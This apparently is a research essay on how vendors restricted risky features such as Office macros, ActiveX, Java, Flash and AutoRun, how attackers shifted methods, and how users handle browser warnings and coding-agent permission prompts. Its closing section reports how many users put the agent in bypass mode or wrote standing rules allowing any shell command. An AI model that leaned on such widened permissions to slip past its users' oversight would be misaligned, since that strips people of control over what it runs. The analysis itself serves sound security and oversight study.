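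The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet, including downloads and email attachments. A macro that an accounts department writes and keeps on its own computers normally doesn't have this label, so it runs as before. This made the new default much less disruptive than a ban on all macros, but it still affected companies that sent macros to their customers.

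The preview began on 12 April. Microsoft had planned to extend the block to ordinary subscribers in June, but it reversed course on 30 June, according to a press report quoted by OSNews. Microsoft hadn't told customers when, on 6 July, a user named Vince Hardwick tried to demonstrate the new feature in a video for his organisation. He noticed that the red bar no longer appeared and asked about it in the comments under the February announcement. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reproduces the reply from Angela Robertson of Microsoft: "Based on feedback received, a rollback has started." She apologised that it had started before the company announced it.

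Microsoft then said in a notice that the rollback was temporary and that the company remained "fully committed to making the default change for all users". Many security researchers were dismayed anyway. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) reports that Sherrod DeGrippo, who led threat research at the email security company Proofpoint, was among those who expressed disappointment. Sophos concluded that Microsoft backed down because enough companies relied on macros from risky sources and were not yet willing to change how they worked.

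### What the feedback was

Microsoft never said exactly what customers had told it, but some complained in public. The most detailed complaint was *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*, posted on 30 June by the owner of a software business (akountourides, 2022). The business's clients filled in information online and downloaded a Word report. Macros in the report copied a number from one part to another and added a tab for uploading the finished document. Before the block, clients just clicked "Enable Content" to run the macros.

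The company had already signed its macros, but each client now also had to add the company as a "Trusted Publisher". When three of its employees tried this on their computers, each ran into a different problem that Microsoft's instructions didn't cover. The owner spent several hours solving one of them after a Microsoft support worker had failed. Clients could hardly be expected to solve such problems themselves.

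Other users had trouble with the instructions too. A commenter on AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft don't give up on this please* pointed out that Microsoft told users to clear the "Unblock" checkbox in one part of its guide and to select it in another. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reverses Office Macro Blocking Decision* (2022) described a user who had trouble with macros he had made himself.

Some of these people objected to the restriction, and others mainly couldn't work out how to make a legitimate exception. Microsoft dealt with the second problem. When it announced on 20 July that it was resuming the rollout, it listed only changes to its documentation, which now explained more clearly, for example, what to do with files on a shared network drive.

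The software company's owner had suggested three changes: letting a client's IT department trust a publisher on everyone's behalf, creating a list of publishers approved by Microsoft, and restoring one-click approval for signed macros. Microsoft's guide now tells administrators how to distribute a publisher's certificate to all their users, which comes close to the first. The guide offers nothing like the other two, and Office still blocks a signed macro from the internet if the computer doesn't already trust the publisher.

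The block began to reach ordinary subscribers on 27 July, 27 days after the reported reversal. Companies on slower update schedules got it in October 2022 or January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024.

Complaints continued after the block returned. One commenter under Microsoft's announcement, whose business produced Excel reports for clients, called the block "one of the most frustrating 'features'" in recent memory and heard from clients about it every day. Another company had bought a certificate to sign its macros so that clients' IT departments would be more willing to trust its financial model. Microsoft wanted this kind of adjustment, although the company had to pay for it and its clients had to make some effort.

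The rollback resembles the first loosening of Bing Chat's turn limits, since in both cases Microsoft gave in to complaints before it had a fix. But Bing's limits kept rising, whereas the macro block returned unchanged and spread to more products. The block probably lasted partly because customers who needed macros had several ways to keep using them.

### Unblocking a file today

To run a blocked macro, a user has to right-click the file in Windows, choose "Properties", tick "Unblock" on the General tab, which removes the Mark of the Web, and reopen the file. The steps are not difficult, but an attacker must now persuade the victim to leave the document and change a setting elsewhere. Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*, the help page that the "Learn More" button opens, advises people who don't know what a downloaded file's macros do to "probably just delete that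 file".

Office makes several other checks before it blocks a macro from the internet. In current subscription versions they run in this order:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder that the user or an administrator has exempted, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a signature from a publisher the computer trusts, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
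4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" on the same file before the new default arrived, the macros run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

The first two exceptions can cover far more than one file. If a user makes the Downloads folder a Trusted Location, macros in everything saved there will run without a check. Trusting a publisher allows every macro signed with the same certificate. The fourth exception exempts files people had already approved before the block, including any malicious ones.

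Windows doesn't add the label to files on drives that use the older FAT32 format, or to files that Microsoft's OneDrive storage service copies to the computer automatically. The new default also doesn't apply to Office for Mac, phones or the web.

### What happened to macro attacks

Attacks using macros fell sharply. In *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), Proofpoint compared the number of email campaigns in October 2021, when Microsoft announced a separate block on an older type of Excel macro, with the number in June 2022. Each campaign was a set of related malicious messages that Proofpoint's researchers had analysed by hand. Computer Weekly gave the approximate numbers behind the percentages.

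| What the campaigns used | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Just under 70 | Just over 21 | Down about two-thirds |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts | About 70 | Close to 200 | Up nearly 175% |
| Windows shortcuts alone | Fewer than 10 | Just over 70 | Up 1,675% |

Container files, such as ZIP archives and ISO disk images, hold other files. They were useful to attackers because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document inside. A user who opened that document saw the old warning bar and could still click "Enable Content". Attackers could also put a shortcut in the container that installed malicious software without a macro.

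The table is a clear example of displacement, in which attackers move to another route after one is closed. Campaigns using containers and shortcuts rose by about 130 a month, while those using macros fell by about 50. These figures can't be combined into a total because the categories can overlap, as when a container holds a document with macros. But they give no sign that malicious email became rarer overall.

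The decline is hard to attribute to the block itself, because the count ends before most customers had it. DeGrippo's explanation is that attackers began looking for alternatives as soon as Microsoft announced its plans. The rollback was too brief to change their minds. The announcement may therefore have had much of its effect before the block protected many people.

Other events also affected the numbers. Proofpoint's overall decline of 66% includes older Excel macros, and the earlier block on those had already taken effect. The criminal group that distributed Emotet caused a spike in March 2022 almost by itself. Such events could easily make a comparison of two months misleading, but October 2021 was not a very unusual starting point. Cybersecurity Dive reported almost 700 campaigns with the newer type of macro in 2021, or about 58 a month.

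Later figures suggest the drop lasted. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023) reported that macros "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data for early 2023. IBM (2024), using its own data, found that spam with malicious macros in Office documents fell by 93% in 2023, with almost none after late March. IBM measured emails and Proofpoint measured campaigns, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but both companies observed the same collapse.

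Neither company measured how many people the attacks harmed. A campaign may consist of a few hundred messages or millions, and most recipients never open the attachment. The counts therefore don't show whether the block prevented infections, because the new methods fooled fewer people, or mainly changed the type of file in the email while attackers stayed just as busy and as successful. Attackers presumably had a reason to prefer macros, so the new methods may have worked less well.

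Attackers did have to work harder. They kept changing methods, partly because Microsoft and other security companies kept closing the new routes.

| Route | When attackers favoured it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO disk images | First half of 2022 | Use fell after Microsoft fixed part of the labelling problem in November 2022 |
| Windows shortcuts | Peaks in June and September 2022 | Use declined |
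| Malicious code hidden in web-page attachments | June to October 2022, and early 2023 | Use fell by 96% in 2023, probably because detection improved |
| OneNote notebooks | January to March 2023 | Use almost stopped, probably because Microsoft blocked dangerous embedded files |
| PDFs and web links | From December 2022 | Attackers kept using them |

One criminal group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried up to six different methods in one month. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes such changes largely to the macro block. Some attackers also went back to a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had patched in 2017, hoping to find companies that had not installed the update.

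PDFs and links are harder to restrict. IBM points out that companies can't block them entirely, because ordinary email is full of both. Attackers also still use the basic trick of the "Enable Content" documents outside Office. SANS notes that in 2025 one prominent group was using ClickFix, which persuades people to copy and run a malicious command to fix a supposed computer problem.

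## How were browser plug-ins and AutoRun restricted?

Microsoft both sold Office and decided what its macros could do. With browser plug-ins, different companies often had those two roles. Adobe made Flash and Oracle made Java, but Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla made the browsers that ran them and could block them. ActiveX and AutoRun were Microsoft features in Microsoft products. All four technologies date from the mid-1990s, and attackers abused them all. They allow a rough test of whether a dangerous feature disappears sooner when users have a substitute, and whether it disappears sooner when the company restricting it doesn't sell it.

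### ActiveX on the web

Microsoft introduced ActiveX in 1996 to let web pages contain small Windows programs called controls. Internet Explorer downloaded a control from a site, installed it and ran it inside the browser. A bank could use one to encrypt payments. But a control had much the same power over the computer as any other program, so attackers could offer a malicious control or exploit a flaw in a legitimate one already installed.

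At first Internet Explorer named an ActiveX control's publisher and asked the user whether to install it. After Windows XP Service Pack 2 in 2004, it blocked the installation until the user clicked on a bar above the page. From 2006, Internet Explorer 7 also kept most of the controls already on a computer switched off until the user allowed them. These were all soft blocks, which the user could override. In 2011 Internet Explorer 9 added a filter that users could turn on to block every control except on sites they chose. Microsoft also had a stricter measure, the "kill bit", a setting that stopped a single control from loading. It usually used this after somebody had found a flaw in the control.

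Microsoft dropped ActiveX only when it launched a new browser, Edge, in 2015. It said in *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) that HTML5 had greatly reduced the need for ActiveX. HTML5 is the version of the web's page language that added video, drawing and other features that had previously required plug-ins. But Microsoft kept Internet Explorer in Windows 10, with ActiveX, for people and companies that depended on it. It later added a mode for old websites to Edge, which administrators can turn on to run ActiveX controls.

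ActiveX worked only on Windows. This once helped Microsoft, because sites that needed ActiveX also needed Internet Explorer. By 2015 ActiveX had become a burden, and an analyst quoted in CIO's *Microsoft nixes ActiveX add-on technology in new Edge browser* said it had "locked IE into the past".

### South Korea's banks

South Korea depended on ActiveX more than any other country because of a security rule. In the 1990s the United States allowed only weak encryption in browsers sold abroad. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) describes how a Korean government agency responded in 1998 by developing its own strong cipher, SEED. The following year the government launched an online banking system that used SEED and government-regulated digital certificates. No browser supported SEED, so the banks supplied it as a plug-in, which they wrote for ActiveX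 because most of their customers used Internet Explorer. The banks also required customers to install antivirus software, a firewall and a program to protect what they typed.

The United States relaxed its limits in 2000, and banks outside Korea used the encryption built into every browser, but Korea kept its rules. A decade later, Internet Explorer still had over 90% of the Korean market, and many Koreans had learned to click "Yes" on any box that popped up.

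Kim and colleagues surveyed 80 people who had banked online both in Korea and abroad, and 70% preferred the foreign services. The sample was young and well educated, so it may exaggerate the discontent. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean services, 14 said they felt more secure, although Kim and colleagues thought the extra software improved security modestly at best. Customers who disliked ActiveX couldn't switch to a bank without it, because the rules applied to every bank.

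The makers of rival browsers faced the same pressure. Mozilla's *PSM/Korean Financial Transactions* quotes a 2009 report saying that Google had decided to support ActiveX in Chrome, "but only in South Korea".

The government began to relent after smartphones arrived, because iPhone owners could not bank or shop on their phones. Kim (2010), in *Non-MS tools to be used for e-banking*, reported that the government was finally admitting the framework had been a mistake. In 2014 foreign fans of a television drama tried to buy the coat its heroine wore, but gave up because of ActiveX and the certificates. The financial regulator then stopped requiring the certificates for online shopping, according to Asia Business Daily. ETNews' *All Of ActiveX Will Be Removed From E-Government Sites By 2017* reported that Internet Explorer still had a 67.77% share in September 2015. In 2016 the government planned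 to remove 3,321 controls, only part of the total, from 1,638 websites, according to Open Government Partnership's *e-Government Service Environment*.

By January 2021 the government had dealt with 99.9% of plug-ins on public-sector websites and 89.7% on private ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Plugin' Completely Disappears from Public Websites*. These figures include security programs that stayed available but became optional.

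Where ActiveX was hard to remove, the government allowed ordinary Windows programs instead, which kept much of the risk. The Nation's *Can Korea successfully ditch ActiveX once and for all?* pointed out that these were similar to the old system. North Korean hackers exploited the banks' security programs in 2023, which led Yun, Jeong and colleagues to study the programs in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2025). In a survey of 400 people, 97% of those who banked online had installed such programs and 59% did not understand what they did. An inspection of 48 people's computers found an average of nine each, many of them years out of date. The attacks have continued. In July 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit AnySign4PC via Hacked Korean Sites to Install Backdoors Without Prompts* reported that visiting a hacked Korean website could infect a computer running a vulnerable version of one of these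 programs, without a click.

### ActiveX in Office

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files could also contain ActiveX controls, and the feature lasted even longer there. The default setting was called "Prompt me before enabling all controls with minimal restrictions". But Microsoft's *Behavior of ActiveX controls embedded in Office documents*, written in 2009, explains that Office gave no prompt for controls marked as safe to start if the document had no macros. Attackers had just taken advantage of this by emailing Word documents containing one of Microsoft's own "safe" controls, which opened a website that exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer. Microsoft called the missing prompt "by design" and explained how worried customers could change the setting.

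The same default was still in place 15 years later, when Office 2024 replaced it with "Disable all controls without notification". Microsoft 365 subscribers began to get the new default in April 2025. In *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365*, Patel (2025) attributed the change to the risk of malicious files and of attackers tricking users, a reason that applied equally in 2009.

Despite the setting's name, most users do see a notification bar when Office blocks the content, but it has no "enable" button. To run a control, the user has to go through several menus to the ActiveX settings and select the old default. Microsoft warns that this changes the setting for every file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio. The override is therefore harder to reach than "Enable Content" was for macros, but it is also much broader, because unblocking a macro exempts only one file.

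Microsoft offers web-based add-ins for new work, but an ActiveX control in an old document becomes a static picture. Some companies may not find out how much they relied on these controls until the controls stop working. One customer commented on Patel's announcement to ask how to find where their organisation used ActiveX.

### Java and the Netscape interface

Java came out in 1995, and browsers soon began to run small Java programs, called applets, inside web pages. The Java plug-in connected to most browsers through NPAPI, an interface Netscape had designed for its own browser in the same period and others then adopted. Unlike an ActiveX control, an applet ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it away from the user's files, but attackers looked for flaws that would let applets escape.

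Java accounted for between a third and a half of the exploits that Microsoft's security products detected in each quarter from mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*. Fixing the flaws didn't help enough, because many people never installed the fixes. The second most exploited Java flaw in the first half of 2011 was one that Java's maker had fixed in December 2008.

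In spring 2012 the Flashback malware used a Java flaw to infect around 600,000 Macs. In January 2013 criminals began exploiting another Java flaw that Oracle, which owned Java, had not yet fixed. Apple and Mozilla acted without waiting for Oracle. Within about a day of the flaw becoming public, Apple used the Mac's built-in malware protection to block the current version of Java in browsers. Mozilla made Java click-to-play in Firefox, so that an applet ran only after the user clicked it. Mozilla then announced that it would do the same to every plug-in except the current version of Flash.

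Google went further and decided to remove the interface itself. NPAPI had become a leading cause of crashes and security incidents, according to the Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013). (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome.) Google planned the removal in stages:

| Date | Stage in Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Blocks NPAPI plug-ins by default, except for a few popular ones |
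| July 2014 | Makes the block harder to bypass |
| January 2015 | Ends the exceptions |
| April 2015 | Turns NPAPI off, with a temporary override for companies and advanced users |
| September 2015 | Removes the override and NPAPI |

Only six NPAPI plug-ins were used by more than 5% of Chrome users in the month before the announcement. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) gives later figures for the share of users who launched each of the six in a given month.

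| Plug-in | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight (Microsoft's rival to Flash) | 15% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Unity (games) | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Facebook Video | 6% | 4.2% | 3% |

Chrome was already blocking Java by default when the first of these figures came out, so the 8.9% were people who had got past the block. The other five plug-ins were on the list of exceptions and ran normally throughout, but Unity still lost four-fifths of its users. The block can't explain that loss, but Google's announcement may, since it gave developers a reason to stop building on a plug-in that had a removal date. Attackers had a similar reason to move away from Office macros before Microsoft's block took effect.

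Java's use fell by almost half between May and October 2014, proportionally more than that of any other plug-in on the list. Google made its block harder to bypass in July, which probably contributed.

Google suggested newer web features, its own Chrome apps and a tool that opened old sites in another browser, but these substitutes were incomplete. In the discussion *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*, a Mexican user objected that his country's tax office relied on Java and Silverlight, and said Google should have a good alternative ready before dropping NPAPI. He ended with "goodbye chrome". Google completed every stage of the removal, though it took nine months longer than the end of 2014, when it had expected to finish.

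### Flash

Flash appeared in 1996 and for years provided most of the web's video, games and animation. Attackers also exploited it heavily. Faulhaber and colleagues counted more than 40 times as many Flash exploits in the second quarter of 2011 as in the first, after attackers discovered two new flaws. Attackers exploited the first flaw through email attachments that claimed to be about the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

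Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, launched in 2007. In an open letter in April 2010, its chief executive, Steve Jobs, defended the decision by citing Flash's poor security, crashes and battery drain. He also said Apple didn't want another company's software to come between it and the developers who wrote apps for its devices. Keeping Flash out served both safety and Apple's commercial interests. iPhone users got video through HTML5 and games through Apple's App Store.

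Desktop browsers restricted Flash, the plug-in almost everyone used, much less than Java. In a 2012 sample of Chrome users, 99.9% ran Flash at least once in 28 days and 12% ran Java (Chromium Blog, 2012). Flash kept working when Chrome dropped NPAPI because Google had moved it to a newer interface (gHacks, *Chrome 42 blocks Java, Silverlight, other plugins by default now*). Mozilla exempted the current version of Flash from click-to-play, and Microsoft built Flash into Edge while leaving out ActiveX.

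Chrome then tightened its limits over more than five years:

| Date | What Chrome did | Desktop users visiting a page with Flash each day |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ran Flash automatically | Over 80% |
| September 2015 | Made some Flash content click-to-play | – |
| September 2016 | Blocked Flash that ran unseen in the background | – |
| December 2016 | Preferred HTML5, and asked before running Flash on sites with nothing else | – |
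| July 2017 | Announced removal by the end of 2020 | 17% |
| Early 2018 | Kept asking for permission | Under 8% |
| July 2019 | Turned Flash off by default | – |
| January 2021 | Removed Flash | – |

ITPro's *Google Chrome finally axes Flash* describes the 2015 and 2016 steps, and the usage figures come from the Chromium Blog's *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (2017) and Slashdot's *End of Flash?*. Chrome's own blocks had given websites a reason to drop Flash, though Google presented the falling figures as a sign that websites were moving away from it. Business Insider's *Google just put the nail in Adobe Flash's coffin* put Chrome's share of desktop users at about half in 2016, so a site that still needed Flash risked annoying about half its desktop visitors.

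On 25 July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020. It explained that browsers had taken over what plug-ins used to do (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2017). Websites had more than three years to convert, much longer than they had with NPAPI. Adobe also built a cut-off into the last versions of the player, which blocked all Flash content from 12 January 2021. Video kept working because most sites had already converted it, but many old games and animations stopped working because nobody had rewritten them.

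### AutoRun and Conficker

Windows 95 introduced AutoRun. When someone inserted a program disc, Windows read a small file on it called autorun.inf and started the installer. This was convenient, and fairly safe while the discs came from factories. But Windows later read the same file on USB drives, so a worm could copy itself to a drive, add an autorun.inf file and run when someone plugged the drive into another computer.

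Some worms also disguised themselves as an option in the menu that Windows often displayed when a user plugged in a drive. A worm could label its entry "Open folder to view files", and clicking it installed the worm.

InternetNews' *Do You Know Where That USB Drive Has Been?* reported that malware using AutoRun grew from 2.17% of detections by the antivirus company ESET in June 2007 to 10.3% nine months later, when it was the most common kind. Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of computers, spreading through AutoRun among other routes. In April 2009, Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to Meet Changes in Threat Landscape* named Conficker as the best-known example of AutoRun abuse and announced that Windows 7 would no longer offer AutoRun for USB drives. Windows 7 kept it for CDs and DVDs because malware usually can't write itself onto them.

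Windows 7 went on sale that October. Most people still had Windows XP or Vista, and Microsoft offered them the change as an optional download, which only helped those who went looking for it. Microsoft did not send the update out automatically until 8 February 2011, 22 months after the announcement.

Adam Shostack, who worked on security at Microsoft, explained in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (2011) why the company was cautious about restricting AutoRun. The feature was working as Microsoft had intended, and the company didn't want to switch it off "without a conversation". Its partners were concerned about the change. Some who needed AutoRun adopted U3, a technology that makes a USB drive appear to be a CD, and others told their customers how to start the software by hand. Microsoft also provided a tool to restore AutoRun. Roel Schouwenberg of the security firm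 Kaspersky Lab had already questioned in *To run or not to run?* (2009) whether media players, satnavs and external drives made any legitimate use of the feature.

Microsoft afterwards published infection rates based on a free tool that checked more than 600 million computers a month for common malware and removed any it found. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports how far the rates fell. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* also covers two versions of Windows that did not get the February update.

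| Windows version | Update in February 2011? | Infections by AutoRun malware, January to May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | Yes | Down 62% |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Yes | Down 68% |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | Yes | Down 82% |
| XP Service Pack 2 | No, because Microsoft no longer supported it | Little change |
| Windows 7 | No, because it already had the change | Little change |

XP Service Pack 2 is a better comparison than Windows 7 for judging the update's effect. Its users were exposed to the same worms but did not get the update, and their infection rate hardly changed. If the worms had been dying out anyway, that rate should have fallen too. Windows 7 had much less room to improve because, before the update, XP users were nearly ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to catch one of these worms, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms*.

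The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports 1.3 million fewer infections on XP and Vista in the three months after the update than in the three months before. It also reports a drop from about 1.8 million infections in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011, but the update can't have caused all of that drop, since the peak came eight months before it. Microsoft's antivirus products also had fewer attempted infections to block on protected computers, presumably because fewer infected machines were spreading the worms.

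Shostack acknowledged that Microsoft could count infections by malware able to use AutoRun, but couldn't tell how each computer had caught it. Conficker, for example, also spread by guessing passwords and exploiting a flaw in Windows.

There are also signs that some malware switched to another way of spreading. Exploits of a flaw in Windows shortcut files rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011, just after the update. Faulhaber and colleagues note that many of the malware families using this flaw had previously spread through AutoRun or malicious shortcuts. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in August 2010, so the exploits worked only on computers without the fix. AutoRun worms were still the most common malware on Windows in the first half of 2012, with a share of 11.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Has Twice the Infections of Windows 7*.

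### Did substitutes bring removal sooner?

The table lists the four cases. The "abuse" column gives a date by which attackers were clearly using the feature on a large scale or, for Office, were known to be using it. Attacks began earlier in every case, so the intervals are minimums.

| Feature | Abuse by | Blocked by default | Removed | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java plug-in | 2010 | January 2013 | September 2015 (Chrome) | Apple, Mozilla and Google |
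| AutoRun for USB drives | 2007–2008 | October 2009 in Windows 7, February 2011 in older versions | Same dates | Microsoft, its maker |
| Flash | 2011 | December 2016 (Chrome) | January 2021 | Browser makers, then Adobe |
| ActiveX in Office | 2009 | 2024–2025 | Still available | Microsoft, its maker |

Substitutes mattered to the companies, since Adobe, Google and Microsoft all cited HTML5 when they dropped plug-ins. But a substitute was not enough. Anyone could replace AutoRun by opening the drive and double-clicking on the installer, and Microsoft still took until 2011. Korean banks could have used ordinary browser encryption from 2000, as banks elsewhere did, but the law kept them from switching for most of two decades. Restricting a feature seems to depend on whether the people who rely on it have actually moved to the substitute. Google, for example, made the exact date of NPAPI's removal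 depend on "usage and user feedback".

A restriction can also help create a substitute for what it restricts. When Apple kept Flash off the iPhone, HTML5 video was still immature, but websites that wanted iPhone visitors had to adopt it. Google's NPAPI deadline probably pushed Unity game developers toward a substitute in the same way.

Apple could be the first to exclude Flash because the iPhone was a new product, so its buyers had no Flash games on it to lose. Microsoft also used new products to drop features, leaving ActiveX out of Edge and AutoRun for USB drives out of Windows 7. It kept both features in the older products, ActiveX for years.

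### Did outsiders act faster than the maker?

Outsiders took the quickest action in the four cases. Apple and Mozilla blocked Java within days in January 2013, whereas Microsoft consulted its partners for 22 months before switching off AutoRun for most users. Restricting ActiveX in Office, which only Microsoft could do, took the longest. A browser maker doesn't lose a sale when an applet stops working, but it gets some of the blame when the applet infects a computer.

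Flash doesn't fit this pattern. As with Java, companies other than its maker could restrict it, yet Chrome took over five years to block Flash by default and almost ten to remove it. Flash probably took longer because more people used it. Blocking it in 2012 would have inconvenienced practically all Chrome users, compared with about one in eight for Java, and they could have switched to another browser in a few minutes. A company that restricts another company's product doesn't share the maker's interest in keeping it, but can still lose its own customers. Google evidently felt this pressure in Korea, if it was ready to add ActiveX to Chrome there.

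The division between maker and outsider was also not always clear. Google's removal of NPAPI ended two of its own plug-ins, Google Earth and Google Talk, and Apple had apps to sell in place of Flash games. There are only four cases, and they differ in several ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of who imposed the restriction from the effect of how many people would have noticed it.

Browser makers could reduce the risk of losing users by restricting plug-ins at the same time. When Adobe announced the end of Flash in 2017, Google and Microsoft published their own timetables the same day (Fortune, 2017). Both companies' browsers would ask users for permission before running Flash, then drop it by the end of 2020. Mozilla and Apple announced similar plans, so a user who wanted to keep Flash would soon have no major browser to switch to.

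## Do users keep the restrictions they are given?

Click-to-play in browsers and the "Enable Content" bar in Office both left the final decision to the user. A soft block like this protects people only if they sometimes decline to click past it. Browser makers can count how often users decline, so the best evidence from before AI agents comes from browser warnings.

### What people do with browser warnings

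By 2013, laboratory studies had persuaded many security experts that people ignore warnings almost automatically. Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this belief against real use in *Alice in Warningland*. They added counters to Chrome and Firefox and recorded 25,405,944 warnings in May and June 2013, all from people who had agreed to share usage data.

Some of the warnings were about sites that spread malicious software, and others about phishing sites, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. The cause may be an eavesdropper, but often it is only a badly configured server. All these warnings filled the page and urged the user to turn back.

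| Warning | Firefox: share clicked past | Chrome: share clicked past | Clicks needed in Firefox | Clicks needed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | 1 | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | 1 | 2 |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% | 3 | 1 |

For every kind of warning except Chrome's SSL warning, people turned back more often than they clicked through. Accuracy probably explains part of this difference, because the list of malware and phishing sites that both browsers used contained almost no false alarms, whereas many SSL warnings appeared when there was no attack. The share of Chrome's malware warnings that people clicked through varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suspect that it rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded a malicious advertisement, because users trusted the site more than the warning.

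Chrome users overrode SSL warnings at a rate 37 percentage points higher than Firefox users, a gap that is harder to explain. Chrome let nobody past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its count left out cases in which people might well have turned back. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and override one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same person would see ten warnings and override nine, a rate of 90%. An override rate can therefore look low because users have already made standing exceptions.

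In Firefox, the box for storing those exceptions permanently was ticked by default, and users unticked it only 21.3% of the times they opened the dialog. Most people kept the default here too, although it removed a protection.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of what they call warning fatigue. Users clicked past Chrome's most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked past a rarer error, for expired certificates, 57.4% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Technical skill didn't seem to make users more cautious. Linux users clicked past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings and Windows users only 8.9%, though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, although the pattern did not hold for every warning. How skilled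 users respond to warnings matters for AI agents because software developers have been their main early users.

### Better warnings, and reasons to ignore them

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a month-long experiment with four versions, each shown more than 4,000 times.

| Version | Share of warnings at which users turned back |
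|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design with a yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text was shorter and avoided technical terms, but it barely changed what people did. The new design had a bright blue button that led back to safety, and it hid the link for continuing until users clicked "Advanced". After Google released the grey version of this design to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

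People obeyed the new warning without understanding it much better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. Only 49.2% of those who read the new text chose the right answer from two options, compared with 37.7% of those who read the old text. Guessing would produce about 50%.

The improvement may have lasted because the warning was rare. Most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to it. By contrast, a coding agent can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

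People also accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles boilerplate they already know, according to a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). A vendor that gives every prompt the same layout may therefore be training its users to accept them all.

Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that rejecting security advice can be rational, because following it takes effort every time, while the attacks it guards against are rare. Akhawe and Felt accept that clicking through false SSL warnings may be safe and rational, but they add that people who see frequent false alarms may learn to dismiss real warnings.

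Suppose each of an agent's permission prompts takes ten seconds to read properly, and one in 10,000 is for a dangerous command. A user who reads them all spends almost 28 hours for each dangerous command. If the user could repair the damage in a morning, clicking "allow" every time saves time. But a client whose records the command would leak is worse off, and has no say in how the user answers the prompts.

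### How many users switch an agent's prompts off?

Most published figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic and are about its coding agent, Claude Code. In the period they cover, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users could get fewer prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that allowed certain commands, or choosing bypass mode.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to trust that builds gradually and to users adjusting the product to their preferences.

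The comparison may exaggerate how much individuals changed. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. Still, they did the smallest share of their work under the default restriction, and that matters more for the restriction's durability than their reasons.

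Anthropic published further figures in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figures on standing rules date from June.

| Way around the prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who had written a standing allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |

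A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do almost anything the user can. About 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent because a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

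A user with such a rule still gets prompts, but not for the most dangerous commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, similarly criticizes "always allow" buttons, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

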